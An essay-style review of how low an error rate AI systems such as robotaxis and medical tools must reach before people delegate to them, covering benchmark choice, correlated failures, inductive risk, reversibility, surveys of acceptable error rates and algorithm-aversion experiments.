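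Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that if the daily death toll on American roads came from a disease, "we would have declared war". In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026), he argues that people hold self-driving cars to a higher standard than human drivers. Nearly every driver believes they are better than average, he writes, so they compare the machine with an idealized version of themselves, and people die while adoption slows.

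Slotkin's argument doesn't depend on RAND's 10% threshold. He cites the robotaxi company Waymo's own figures, according to which its cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers on the same roads, over more than 220 million miles. He adds that peer-reviewed analyses have reached similar conclusions. If the figures are right, Waymo roughly reached the level RAND called nearly perfect, at least for serious crashes in the places it serves, after driving less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in a year. That strengthens the case for expanding a fleet that is already much better than human drivers, and makes it harder to justify releasing barely better cars so that they can learn.

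### Which human?

The expected-harm rule needs a human error rate, and the answer can depend on which humans are used to set it. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) proposed using the average driver's. Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that this average includes people no one would choose as a driver. His *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?* (2023) lists alcohol impairment in 28% of fatal crashes, speeding in 26% and distraction in 9%, with some overlap.

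Taking out the drunk drivers alone makes a difference. Suppose they drive 2% of all miles, a figure chosen only for illustration. Sober drivers then drive 98% of the miles but have only 72% of the fatal crashes, so their rate is

0.72 / 0.98 ≈ 0.73

of the average. A car that is 10% safer than average would have about 22% more fatal crashes per mile than a sober driver.

Whether drunk drivers belong in the benchmark depends on who would otherwise be driving, because that affects the expected harm. If a robotaxi takes people home from bars, the benchmark should include drunk drivers, and in a higher proportion than among drivers overall. If a careful driver is deciding whether to let a car take over her commute, she should compare it with herself, allowing for Slotkin's warning that she probably overrates her own driving. The standard in British law is a "careful and competent" driver, which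 may be sensible policy but doesn't measure who gets replaced.

Death rates depend on roads and vehicles as well as drivers. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that deaths per mile differ by a factor of about five between the safest and most dangerous types of road in Pennsylvania. A car that drives only on the safest type could look several times safer than the average driver without being any better at driving.

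Koopman and law professor Widen also describe a "risk subsidy." In their example, driverless cars have 10% fewer deaths than the human-driven fleet, but all of the improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. A person driving the same new car would do better than the computer. They cite an analysis by Noah Goodall in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off, after adjustment. The fair comparison is with a person who has the same equipment. Baeza-Yates similarly wanted to compare Hinton's AI surgeon with a human surgeon who had AI support.

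These points all concern how to apply the rule correctly. A sober driver buying a new car should often demand that a self-driving system be much more than 10% better than the average driver, but only because her real alternative is to drive the new car herself, which is already safer than average.

### When every copy fails together

Suppose 1,000 sites, such as hospitals or pumping stations, each have their own human operator, and each operator has an independent 2% chance of a serious failure in a given year. The expected number of failures is 20 a year, and in more than nineteen years out of twenty there will be between 12 and 29. If one shared model with a 1% annual chance of failing everywhere at once replaces the operators, the expected number drops to 10, but most years will have no failures and about one year in a hundred will have 1,000.

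If 1,000 failures together are exactly 1,000 times as bad as one, the shared model is the better choice. Often they are worse than that. When 20 hospitals can't treat patients, the neighbouring hospitals take them in, but if all 1,000 fail there is nowhere to send anybody. Let each failure in a mass breakdown cost *k* times as much as an isolated one. The machine then does less expected harm only if its yearly chance of failing everywhere is below

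2% / *k*.

With the 1% figure above, the two options are equal at *k* = 2, but at *k* = 5 the machine's error rate has to be below 0.4%. This is a reason to demand a lower error rate from the machine than from a person, and it depends on what happens when the backup runs out.

The owner of the sites could meet this requirement without perfecting the model by running different models at different sites, keeping some human operators, or installing each update at ten sites first. A staged update limits the damage from a flaw that appears quickly, but doesn't help with one that occurs only during a particular storm or power cut.

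Slotkin opens his essay with a December 2025 power cut in San Francisco that darkened traffic signals across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated dead signals as four-way stops, sometimes asking remote staff to confirm, and the requests came in faster than the staff could clear them. Cars stopped with their hazard lights on, several at the same intersections. Waymo later reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections, and nobody was hurt. Slotkin thinks the cars performed safely and the public misread the episode. It was also a correlated failure, in which one event overloaded one office that every car depended on. It did little harm because the cars all responded by stopping, though a stopped car can still block a fire engine. In 2024, Koopman and Widen had named a large power cut affecting traffic signals as a possible trigger for this kind of failure.

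Groups of people can also fail for a shared reason. Drivers on an icy road all face the same hazard, and a generation of surgeons shared the mistaken theory behind radical mastectomy. But drivers differ in skill and caution, so a single hazard rarely makes all of them crash.

Shared flaws also make a good record less informative. A thousand independent operators provide a thousand observations a year, but copies of a single model provide something closer to one when the danger is a flaw that stops them all at once. A model with a 1% yearly chance of such a failure has a 90% chance of ten clean years, and a model with a 10% yearly chance still has a 35% chance. Ten clean years alone are therefore not enough to tell the two models apart confidently.

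### How sure to be before accepting the claim

This section has so far assumed that the error rates are known. In practice, somebody has to decide whether to accept a claim, such as "this system kills fewer patients than our staff do", that may be false. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how much evidence a scientist should require depends on how bad a mistake would be. A claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison needs stronger support than a claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk.

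The argument is easy to put into numbers. Let *q* be the probability that the claim is false. If it is true, delegation saves *B* lives, and if it is false, delegation costs *L* lives. Accepting the claim is worthwhile when

*q* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

If a hospital expects a dosing system to save 10 patients a year if it is better than the staff and kill 90 if it is not, the hospital should be more than 90% sure that it is better before delegating. If the possible loss were only 10 patients, the threshold would be 50%. The system only has to be better than the staff in both cases, but the required confidence differs. This difference follows from the expected-harm rule once the hospital accounts for its uncertainty.

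Slotkin and RAND would reply that the formula also includes *B*, so the more lives a good system would save, the less certainty its users should require. Inductive risk includes the deaths caused by waiting too long as well as those caused by accepting a system too early.

Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument in 2000 to decisions made earlier in research, such as how pathologists classify borderline tissue samples from rats exposed to dioxin. Choosing which crashes to count is a similar decision. Koopman and Widen imagine a robotaxi fleet that other drivers hit from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars, perhaps because the robotaxis brake for no visible reason. The driver behind is legally at fault each time. If the company counts only the crashes its cars legally caused, it leaves these out, an error that favours deployment. Koopman and Widen want companies to report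 both the number of crashes their cars legally caused and the total number they were in.

People sometimes demand a lower error rate from machines because they are unsure how the machines will perform. According to a student's notes on the discussion after his 2023 talk, Koopman said driverless cars need to be 100 times better than human drivers, with a factor of ten for uncertainty about how the cars will perform and another for the way they redistribute risk. The first factor should shrink as evidence accumulates, so a regulator that wrote it permanently into law would hold later cars to a stricter standard because it had known too little about earlier ones.

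### When a decision is hard to reverse

The choice between a human and a machine should depend on whether the decision to delegate can be reversed if it goes badly. The permanence of the harm is not by itself a reason to prefer the human, because death is irreversible whoever causes it.

Suppose a hospital group is considering a system that it would use for ten years. There is a 70% chance that the system saves 10 lives a year and a 30% chance that it costs 20 lives a year, and a year of use anywhere would reveal which. If the group can withdraw it after the first year, adopting now saves

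0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 = 64

lives on average. If it can't withdraw, because it has dismissed its staff and rebuilt its wards around the system, the figure is

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10.

Waiting a year for another hospital's results, and adopting the system only if it works, saves 0.7 × 90 = 63. So waiting makes almost no difference when the decision is reversible, and is far better when it isn't. Economists call the advantage of waiting option value.

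Waiting helps only if somebody learns something in the meantime. If no other hospital tries the system, the group faces the same gamble a year later with nine years left, and the irreversible choice is worth 9 lives instead of 10. RAND's claim about learning through use therefore matters a great deal, because if nobody can learn without deployment, a simple delay has almost no benefit to offset that loss.

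A small trial avoids most of the problem. If the group uses the system at a tenth of its sites for the first year, keeps its staff, and expands only after good results, it saves about 63 lives on average and doesn't need to rely on anyone else for evidence. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to start small and be able to reverse the decision, but not to require a lower error rate from a system that the trial has already shown to be better.

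Driverless cars are easier to withdraw than many systems, since an operator can stop its fleet or send out new software. But a defective update can spread just as quickly, and may reach every car before anyone notices the first crash.

### Whose risk goes up

A machine can reduce total deaths while making some people less safe. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines robotaxis whose passengers never die but which triple the risk to pedestrians who can't afford to ride in them. About 40,000 people died on American roads in 2022, including about 7,500 pedestrians. Tripling the pedestrian deaths and eliminating all others would still cut the total by more than 40%, so these robotaxis would satisfy the expected-harm rule.

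Many people would not accept automated vehicles that reduced total deaths but killed more pedestrians, because those pedestrians would be giving up some of their own safety to make other people safer. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) makes the same point about cyclists, and adds that maximizing the number of lives saved is a utilitarian position, not a neutral starting point. A European Commission report that Koopman and Widen cite recommends that no category of road user should face increased risk, even if total risk falls.

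A rule like this requires fewer errors than the expected-harm rule, but only errors of a particular kind. Koopman's robotaxis could not launch until their pedestrian death rate fell to a third of the imagined rate, however much safer they were for passengers. Deciding what counts as a group is hard. Pedestrians clearly count, but if every street or every age and occupation does too, almost any change will leave some group slightly worse off, including changes that nobody objects to.

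The case is different if the machine lowers everyone's risk but sometimes kills someone who would have survived with a human driver. Nobody can know before the launch who those people will be, and each of them has reason to prefer the lower risk. Keeping human drivers would save them, but a larger number of other people would die, and nobody can identify those people in advance either.

Koopman argues that if a robotaxi hits a child on a sled because nobody trained it for sleds, statistics will not matter to the public once it sees a picture of the child. Bloom quotes this and agrees that people react that way, but thinks they should try to get over it. Koopman's prediction is plausible, and a company that ignores it may provoke the backlash that Kalra feared. The public's reaction is not enough to justify a stricter standard for machines, but Koopman partly provides another reason. If a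 competent driver would have avoided the child, the crash probably reveals a defect that engineers can fix, and they should fix it even if the fleet is already safer than human drivers. Whether to take the cars off the road in the meantime depends on what would replace them.

His most striking example combines several of these objections. Deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a marked school crossing, hit by a speeding robotaxi that has just run a red light. Those 10,000 deaths exceed the number of pedestrians of all ages killed now, so the risk to children has risen enormously, which alone is enough reason to reject the cars. If the cars ran red lights but killed fewer children than human drivers do, there would be much less reason to keep them off the road, but just as much reason to demand a repair.

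Responsibility is a separate problem. Koopman and Widen point out that courts judge the particular case, and that "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide". If a driverless car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian while its passenger is asleep, they want the law to hold the manufacturer responsible under the same standard of negligence it would apply to a human driver. This seems right but has little to do with the tolerable error rate. Even if a car killed only one person in a billion trips, that person's family would need someone to answer for the death, and a manufacturer could accept full liability for a car with a worse record.

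The need for consent doesn't lower the tolerable rate much either. Passengers can accept a risk that other road users, as Koopman told his audience, did not sign up for, but those road users didn't sign up for human drivers either. They can fairly refuse to bear more risk just so that developers can improve the cars sooner. Kalra and Groves don't ask them to, since the earliest cars they consider are already safer than the average driver, but a company that tests an immature system in traffic might.

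### How much of the stricter standard survives

Even when a simple count of failures suggests that a machine will do less harm than a person, there are two reasons to require a still lower error rate. Its failures may happen at the same time and do more damage than the same number spread out, or it may raise the risk for some identifiable group. Uncertainty and irreversibility are reasons to require more evidence, small trials and a way to withdraw. Concerns about responsibility call for liability rules. The fact that the machine's victims are different people is not, by itself, a reason for anything stricter.

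Koopman and Slotkin agree more than their tone suggests. Koopman would set a minimum for each aspect of safety, such as total harm, risk to vulnerable people and obedience to traffic law. He writes that perfection isn't the goal and that a car that meets every minimum shouldn't have to improve further before it's allowed on the road. Slotkin could accept most of that list, but the two would still disagree about how much a street full of stopped cars should count against a fleet that injured nobody.

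Neither of the two remaining reasons justifies requiring near-perfection in general. In the example of the 1,000 sites, a mass failure five times as bad per site as an isolated one lowered the limit from 2% to 0.4%, which is demanding but far from perfect. If a mass failure were a thousand times as bad, because it brought down the services that every site needs to recover, the limit would be 0.002%, or one chance in 50,000 a year. One model controlling a whole country's electricity grid might come near that case, but a single robot surgeon with human colleagues in the next room doesn't.

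## What error rates people say they would accept

Under the expected-harm rule, a machine is acceptable if it does less harm than the person it replaces. Most survey respondents want a larger improvement than that. How large depends on the task and the kind of error. It also depends on how researchers ask the question, because respondents can ask for a machine that never fails without giving anything up.

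### Missed emergencies and needless referrals

Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, report a survey that they mailed in 2025 to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden. Of these, 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied. The questionnaire described three tasks: sorting patients with chest pain, sorting patients with sore throats, and spotting heart attacks on an ECG. For each task it gave the human success rate, and respondents stated the largest number of cases that an AI should be allowed to miss or to refer needlessly. These are the answers for chest pain:

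| | Nurse | AI, according to physicians | AI, according to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies referred, out of 100 | 84 | 95 | 100 |
| Needless referrals, out of 100 patients who don't need one | 66 | 50 | 50 |

Physicians would accept an AI that misses 5 emergencies where the nurse misses 16, but they asked for only about a quarter fewer needless referrals. This makes sense if a missed heart attack does far more harm than an unnecessary trip to hospital. Answers for the other two tasks followed a similar pattern.

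Meeting both demands is much harder than meeting either one alone. Suppose a machine gives each patient a risk score and refers everyone above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more emergencies but also refers more people who are fine, and raising it does the opposite. If the scores of emergency and non-emergency patients follow bell curves of equal width, a machine no better than the nurse at telling the two groups apart could catch 95 emergencies by needlessly referring about 86 patients. It could also reduce needless referrals to 50, but would then catch only about 72 emergencies. To meet both demands, it must separate the groups better. On the AUC scale, where 1 is a perfect ranking, the nurse's figures correspond to about 0.66 and the physicians' demands to about 0.88.

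The public's demand is even harder to meet. If the scores for emergencies and other cases form overlapping bell curves, the machine can catch every emergency only by referring everybody. Even catching 99 emergencies out of 100, while needlessly referring 50 of every 100 other patients, would take an AUC of about 0.95. Rasmus Arvidsson, a general practitioner, says in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* that an AI which calls everyone sick never misses a serious disease but is useless.

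Respondents named the two limits separately, so their answers don't show how many needless referrals they would accept to avoid one missed emergency. On the same assumptions, a machine that just met the physicians' demand could miss 1 in 100 emergencies instead of 5 if its users let needless referrals rise from 50 to about 75 per 100 patients without an emergency. If one chest-pain patient in ten had an emergency (an invented figure), the stricter setting would catch four more emergencies per 1,000 patients and send about 225 more people to hospital needlessly. Probably only some of the people who wanted no misses would accept that trade-off.

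Arvidsson and colleagues note that many existing systems do not meet these limits. Their survey is stronger than most on this subject because it sampled people at random, but only about 155 members of the public answered, and the 69% who did not respond may think differently.

### Which colleague the machine has to beat

Radiology staff in Copenhagen also set a stricter error limit for AI than for people. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) describe how a new algorithm misclassified the first patient it assessed for knee osteoarthritis. The department was using it to sort patients without immediate supervision, although trained staff read every image later. The team were surprised at how sceptical they became after one mistake in a low-risk task, and wanted a limit to judge the algorithm against.

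At a morning meeting in February 2022, the team used a phone app to ask colleagues what error rate they would accept from radiologists and radiographers reporting this condition, and then what rate they would accept from AI models. The 44 respondents, who included secretaries and administrators, accepted an average of 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI. In earlier research, human readers had erred in 10% to 14% of such cases and the algorithm in 13%. The rate accepted for humans was therefore close to their actual performance, but neither they nor the algorithm had met the rate accepted for AI.

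The poll is weak evidence, as Lenskjold and colleagues partly acknowledge. Everyone answered the question about humans first, which gave them a figure to go below when they answered about AI. The averages also leave out a 45th person, an outlier who would have accepted a 30% error rate from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person changes the averages to about 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for AI, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the difference would no longer be statistically significant.

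*Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Partridge, Janda and colleagues, 2025) asked dermatologists in Australia a question that referred to colleagues rather than percentages. The survey received 122 completed responses, a response rate of 16.2%, and about 7% of respondents skipped this question.

| The AI's error rate must be | To help a dermatologist diagnose | For melanoma screening by non-specialists |
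|---|---|---|
| Better than the best dermatologist's | 22% | 15% |
| Equal to the best | 30% | 23% |
| Better than the average | 18% | 24% |
| Equal to the average | 19% | 25% |
| Equal to the worst | 4% | 7% |

For help with diagnosis, 52% of respondents wanted an AI at least as good as the best dermatologist. They were stricter about this tool than about one for non-specialists, even though an expert will check its advice. One likely reason is that a dermatologist gains little from an adviser weaker than herself, whereas a health worker with no specialist training gains a lot from an average specialist's opinion. If so, the answers fit the expected-harm rule fairly well, because the right benchmark is whoever would otherwise do the job.

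In an earlier Australian survey, from 2019, 63% of 97 dermatologists wanted an AI to be at least as good as the best specialists. Dermatologists may have relaxed their standard since then, but the samples are so small that the difference could be due to chance.

The answers a survey offers also affect its results. Radiologists surveyed for *Radiologists' Expectations of Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer Imaging* chose the sensitivity they wanted from five options between 80% and 99%, and the specificity from five between 75% and 95%, so nobody could choose 70% or 100% for either. The invitation went to 7,929 email addresses and appeared on social media, but only 161 people finished the survey, and they may well have been unusually interested in AI.

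### Self-driving cars four to five times as safe

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, found a way to measure tolerance without asking anyone for a number. They showed 499 people in China a series of traffic risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and asked how acceptable each one was. About half the respondents judged human-driven vehicles and the rest judged self-driving ones. If *A* is the share of people who accept a risk and *f* is how often the harm occurs, the answers in each group closely fitted a curve of the form

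*A* = *a* − *b* log *f*,

where *a* and *b* are constants for that group. The curve can also be read backwards, to find the frequency that a given share of people would accept. At equal levels of acceptance, deaths from self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times rarer than deaths from human-driven ones. Since each person judged only one kind of vehicle, nobody could set a stricter limit for the machine by deliberately undercutting an earlier answer, as the staff in Copenhagen could.

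In a follow-up, *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent put similar questions to 549 people in South Korea and compared their answers with those of the original Chinese respondents. The table shows how many times safer self-driving vehicles had to be.

| Harm | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage only | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Death | 4.7 | 5.5 |

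A car four times as safe causes 75% fewer deaths, and Kalra and Groves modelled that reduction as one of their two stricter launch standards. Liu and colleagues accept that enforcing such a standard could lead to many deaths. They suggest looking for a middle ground and don't intend regulators to use their figures immediately.

The limits themselves are hard to take literally. Half of the South Korean respondents would accept human driving only if it killed no more than about 1 person in 100,000 a year, when the real figure was about 8.5. For half of the Chinese respondents the limit was about 0.2, and the real figure was nearly 19. They rejected a risk that most of them presumably take whenever they travel by road. People put up with dangerous roads because they need to get to places, but they can tick "never accept" on a questionnaire without giving up any travel. The ratio between the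 limits for the two kinds of vehicle is more believable than either limit, provided that respondents understated their tolerance for both by about the same factor.

Liu, Wang and Vincent then looked for the reason for the gap. They asked 292 students in China to imagine a taxi ride, either with a human driver or in a self-driving car, and told them that the driver or car was exactly as safe as the average human driver. On scales from 1 to 10, students who imagined the self-driving car reported more fear and dread (6.3 against 4.0), less trust in its driving (5.4 against 6.4) and less acceptance of the risk (4.7 against 5.4). A survey of 273 South Korean students gave similar results.

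Mediation analysis estimates how much of a difference a third factor accounts for. In both countries, it linked the lower acceptance of risk to lower trust, not to fear. But fear accounted for a drop of about 1.2 points in the South Korean students' willingness to ride, compared with 0.4 for lower trust.

This supports the trust explanation but doesn't establish it. The researchers measured trust and acceptance at the same time and didn't experimentally change either, so some students may have reported low trust because they had already rejected the risk. Low trust could also mean that students doubted the car was as safe as they were told, in which case they weren't holding it to a stricter standard. Liu and colleagues, drawing on work by Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, suggest that openness about how the cars make decisions would help build trust.

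Finally, 120 young South Koreans were asked to consider a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. They accepted its risk about as readily as the earlier group had accepted the human driver's (4.61 against 4.62), though it frightened them more. Liu and colleagues take this to confirm that self-driving cars must be four to five times as safe. But they tested no safety level between equally safe and five times as safe, so people might have accepted a taxi twice as safe just as readily.

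### Tools at work and agents at home

Most AI tools don't drive cars or diagnose patients, and people are less strict about their accuracy. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) reports a September 2024 online survey of 300 adults in four English-speaking countries. Among the 170 who answered both questions, 24.1% called accuracy "extremely important" in tools they use for work, and 8.8% said the same of tools they use in their private lives. Including those who answered "very important", the shares were 67.0% for work and 32.9% for private life.

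The gap is large enough to appear under several methods of analysis. But respondents said how important accuracy was, not how many errors they would tolerate, and the survey did not define "accurate". Two people with the same views about errors could answer differently if one pictured a wrong restaurant recommendation and the other a wrong figure in a tax return. Respondents who relied more heavily on AI for their work were less likely to set a stricter standard at work than at home. Reliance may have made them comfortable with occasional errors, or it may be that only people who were already comfortable came to rely on AI.

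Some people will take advice from a machine but not delegate to it at any stated error rate. TechRadar's *Brits still aren't comfortable handing over too much control to AI* describes a survey of 2,000 British adults about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. In the survey, 34% would not be comfortable with any AI control, 27% preferred an agent to prepare things and wait for their approval, and 23% would let it handle routine tasks but wanted to approve the important ones. TBD National Center's *America Meets the Self-Driving Car* reports that three in four people in the United States want to be able to take over a self-driving vehicle if something goes wrong.

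### Comfort and trust in 2026

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that 71% would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, including 43% who would be "not at all comfortable". Only 7% would be very or extremely comfortable. Attitudes were a little more favorable in an Ipsos survey of 23,722 adults in 31 countries, where 36% said they would feel safe in a self-driving car, according to Down To Earth's *Around 47% globally find EVs appealing*.

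Opinion on self-driving cars varies widely between countries. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* describes Britons as the most wary, with 73% uneasy. According to the full results in Auto Express's *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, between 61% and 65% were uncomfortable in the United States, Germany, France, Italy and Spain. Singapore (43% comfortable, 44% not) and Poland (39% comfortable, 41% not) were almost evenly split.

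Patients are also divided on whether to trust medical AI. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, a survey of about 13,500 patients, 48.5% were confident that AI would improve health care and 43.6% trusted it to give accurate information about their diagnosis. Among the 211 who rated themselves experts on AI, 77.3% were confident it would improve care.

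None of these figures can be converted into a tolerable error rate. A person who is uncomfortable with a machine may hold it to the same standard as a human and reject it because she thinks it is less safe. In an April 2026 survey of 2,898 American vehicle owners, JD Power found that 43% believed fully automated semi-trucks were less safe than trucks with human drivers. Other objections have nothing to do with accidents. In the eight-country study, more than 60% of Britons expected driverless vehicles to harm jobs.

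Some people just want a human driver. When YouGov asked 1,000 British adults in October 2025 to choose between taxis of equal cost and convenience, 85% chose the one with a human driver and 6% chose the driverless one. hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* reports an American poll in which 32% would still choose a human driver even if robotaxis were cheaper and guaranteed to be safe. If they meant it, no error rate would be low enough for them. More likely, some didn't believe the guarantee, since any car can crash.

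A Cox Automotive survey comes closer to measuring a required standard. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* reports that, among people who had never ridden in a robotaxi, 64% would want it to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. That could mean 20% safer to one person and 95% safer to another. If Waymo's own figures are right, its cars are already about 17 times as safe as human drivers when measured by serious crashes, far beyond what the Chinese and South Korean respondents required. Most Americans were still uneasy in 2026. They may not have heard the figures, may not believe a company's account of its own cars, or may object to something other than the crash rate.

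### Riders and non-riders

People who have ridden in a driverless car like the idea much more than people who haven't. In the Pew Research Center survey, 40% of past riders would be very or extremely comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. In the Cox survey, 83% of riders said their view of autonomous vehicles had improved after a ride. These results suggest, but don't prove, that experience reduces the fear and that the demand for near-perfect machines will fade as more people take a ride.

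The comparison can't show that riding changed anyone's mind, because riders chose to ride. Only 5% of Pew's respondents, or roughly 250 people, had done so. Comfortable riders make up 2% of all adults, and comfortable non-riders about 4.75%. Even if riding had never changed anyone's mind, the figures would be the same as long as about 30% of the comfortable people and about 3% of the others had taken a ride. It would not be surprising if enthusiasts were nine or ten times as likely as other people to try a robotaxi.

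A JD Power study of robotaxi riders, which Business Wire published in 2023, gives direct evidence that many were keen beforehand. It describes them as early adopters of new technology. During the ride, 51% kept a level of trust that was already high, 47% gained trust and 2% lost it. Rides do seem to reassure some people, but these riders were willing to get in, and the effect on someone who would refuse could be weaker or even negative. Surveys also disagree on how many people have ridden in a robotaxi. Cox found about one in five, four times Pew's figure from earlier in the year, which suggests that the two surveys reached rather different groups.

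InsideEVs reports a survey of more than 3,000 American consumers in which 52% of those in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, against 34% elsewhere. Comparing people by where they live reduces self-selection, because living near robotaxis is less of a personal choice than riding in one. But Waymo chose its cities, and people who live in them may have been friendlier to new technology before the cars arrived.

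The wording of the question can also change how people who have never ridden in a driverless vehicle answer. Opinium, a British polling company, found that people were more open to driverless vehicles when asked about particular journeys than when asked in general. It found that 28% were likely to use one to get to a medical appointment, and the same share to get to the airport.

A randomized experiment would separate the effect of riding in a robotaxi from the enthusiasm of people who choose to ride. Researchers could recruit people who have never used a robotaxi, including reluctant ones, offer free rides to a random half, and later ask everyone what accident rate they would accept. They would have to compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, whether or not they rode, because the people who accepted a ride would again be the more willing ones.

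## Experiments on why people judge machine errors more harshly, and what explanations change

Surveys show how much safer people want a machine to be, but not why. To find out why, researchers have run experiments that change one thing at a time. They let some participants watch a machine make mistakes, let others adjust its output, and told others that most drivers overrate themselves, then compared each group with people who got none of this. Some researchers also paid participants for accuracy, so anyone who turned down a better machine lost money.

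### Watching a machine make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to play an admissions officer and use application files to predict how well real business-school students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. In the first of five studies, the researchers randomly assigned 361 participants to see the model's predictions next to the true results, to make their own predictions and see how they turned out, to do both, or to do neither. Everyone then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on the model's next ten predictions or on their own. In two of the later studies, the task was instead to rank American states by their number of departing airline passengers. In another, participants chose between the model and a different participant.

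The model predicted more accurately than people in all five studies. Human errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in predictions about students, and 90% to 97% larger in predictions about airline passengers. But people who had seen how the model performed were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Across the studies, 741 participants saw both sets of predictions, and the model did better for 83% of them. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even those who had seen the model do better were significantly less likely to choose it than people who had never seen how it performed.

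Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. Their confidence ratings suggest that it arises because people start with more confidence in the model than in themselves and lose more of it after seeing results. On a scale from 1 to 5, people in the first study who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at 3.04, while those who had seen only the model's results rated it at 2.49. Seeing their own results lowered people's confidence in themselves from 2.70 to 2.47, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

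Losing some confidence was reasonable, because the model missed a student's true rank by about 23 places out of 100 on average, which was probably worse than many people had expected. Their bets were harder to defend, since most people who ended up equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human. In the first study, relying on oneself earned an average bonus of $1.38, against $1.78 for relying on the model. The model's lead may have been hard to see in 15 noisy examples, but the effect also appeared in the airline task, where the model made about half as much error as the human.

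### What a little control does

The same researchers looked for a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). They asked 288 people to predict students' percentile on a maths test and told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, 32% chose to use them, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles.

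Dietvorst and colleagues then tested 816 new participants, varying how much they could change the model's predictions. Of those who couldn't change anything, 47% chose the model. The share was 71% among those who could change predictions by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5, and 68% with a limit of 2. Moving a prediction by 2 percentiles can do little to reduce an average error of 17.5, so people can't have wanted control mainly to fix errors. Those with the 2-percentile limit moved predictions by only 1.33 on average.

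People who could make small changes also predicted more accurately, because more of them used the model. Giving people more freedom to change its predictions didn't always improve accuracy. In the airline task, 77% chose the model when they could overrule half of its predictions by any amount, but the group as a whole did no better than people who had to use the model unchanged or not at all. In a final study, people who could adjust the model kept more of their confidence in it after seeing it err.

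This is good news for forecasting tools, because it gets people to use something better than their own guesses, with little loss of accuracy. But it should somewhat worry regulators of dangerous machines. Many people want to be able to take over a self-driving car. If they react as these participants did, a stop button that works too late to prevent a crash might reassure them nearly as much as one that works in time. This is a guess, because the experiments involved small bonuses, not physical danger.

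### When people prefer the algorithm

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite preference in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Participants estimated things like a stranger's weight from a photograph or a song's place in the charts, and could revise their estimates after receiving advice. They moved further towards the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from other people.

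The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and those of Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model make mistakes were also more confident in it than in the human. In both sets of experiments, people were less inclined to favour the machine over their own judgement than over another person's. Logg's participants could also move part of the way towards the advice, while Dietvorst's participants in the first experiments had to accept all of the model's predictions or none. When people could adjust the predictions slightly, most of them chose the model too.

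Experience in a field seems to make people rely less on algorithms. Logg's team also tested professional forecasters in national security, who gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

Handing over control in medicine or transport resembles Dietvorst's conditions more than Logg's. The machine takes over the whole task, often from experts who think they do it well, and its failures make the news. A hospital that tests a system by asking staff for their first impressions could therefore get favorable answers, only for staff to lose trust in the system after its first serious mistake.

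### Why people want a safer car than driver

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) ran three studies of self-driving cars to separate algorithm aversion from another possible cause, people's inflated opinion of their own driving. They preregistered all three, publishing their predictions and planned analyses before collecting data.

In the first study, 1,745 Americans from a nationally representative panel said how safe a ride would have to be before they took it. Half were asked about a self-driving car and half about a human driver for a company such as Uber. The scale ran from 0, for the accident rate of the average driver, to 100, for no accidents. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. At 75% and 90% safer than average, people were less willing to ride in the self-driving car than with an equally safe human driver,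 but there was no clear difference at 10% or 50%.

The same people estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%. Drunk and reckless drivers raise the average, so overconfidence need not explain all of this, but the typical driver is very unlikely to have only a third of the average number of accidents. Those who rated themselves higher also required the car to be safer.

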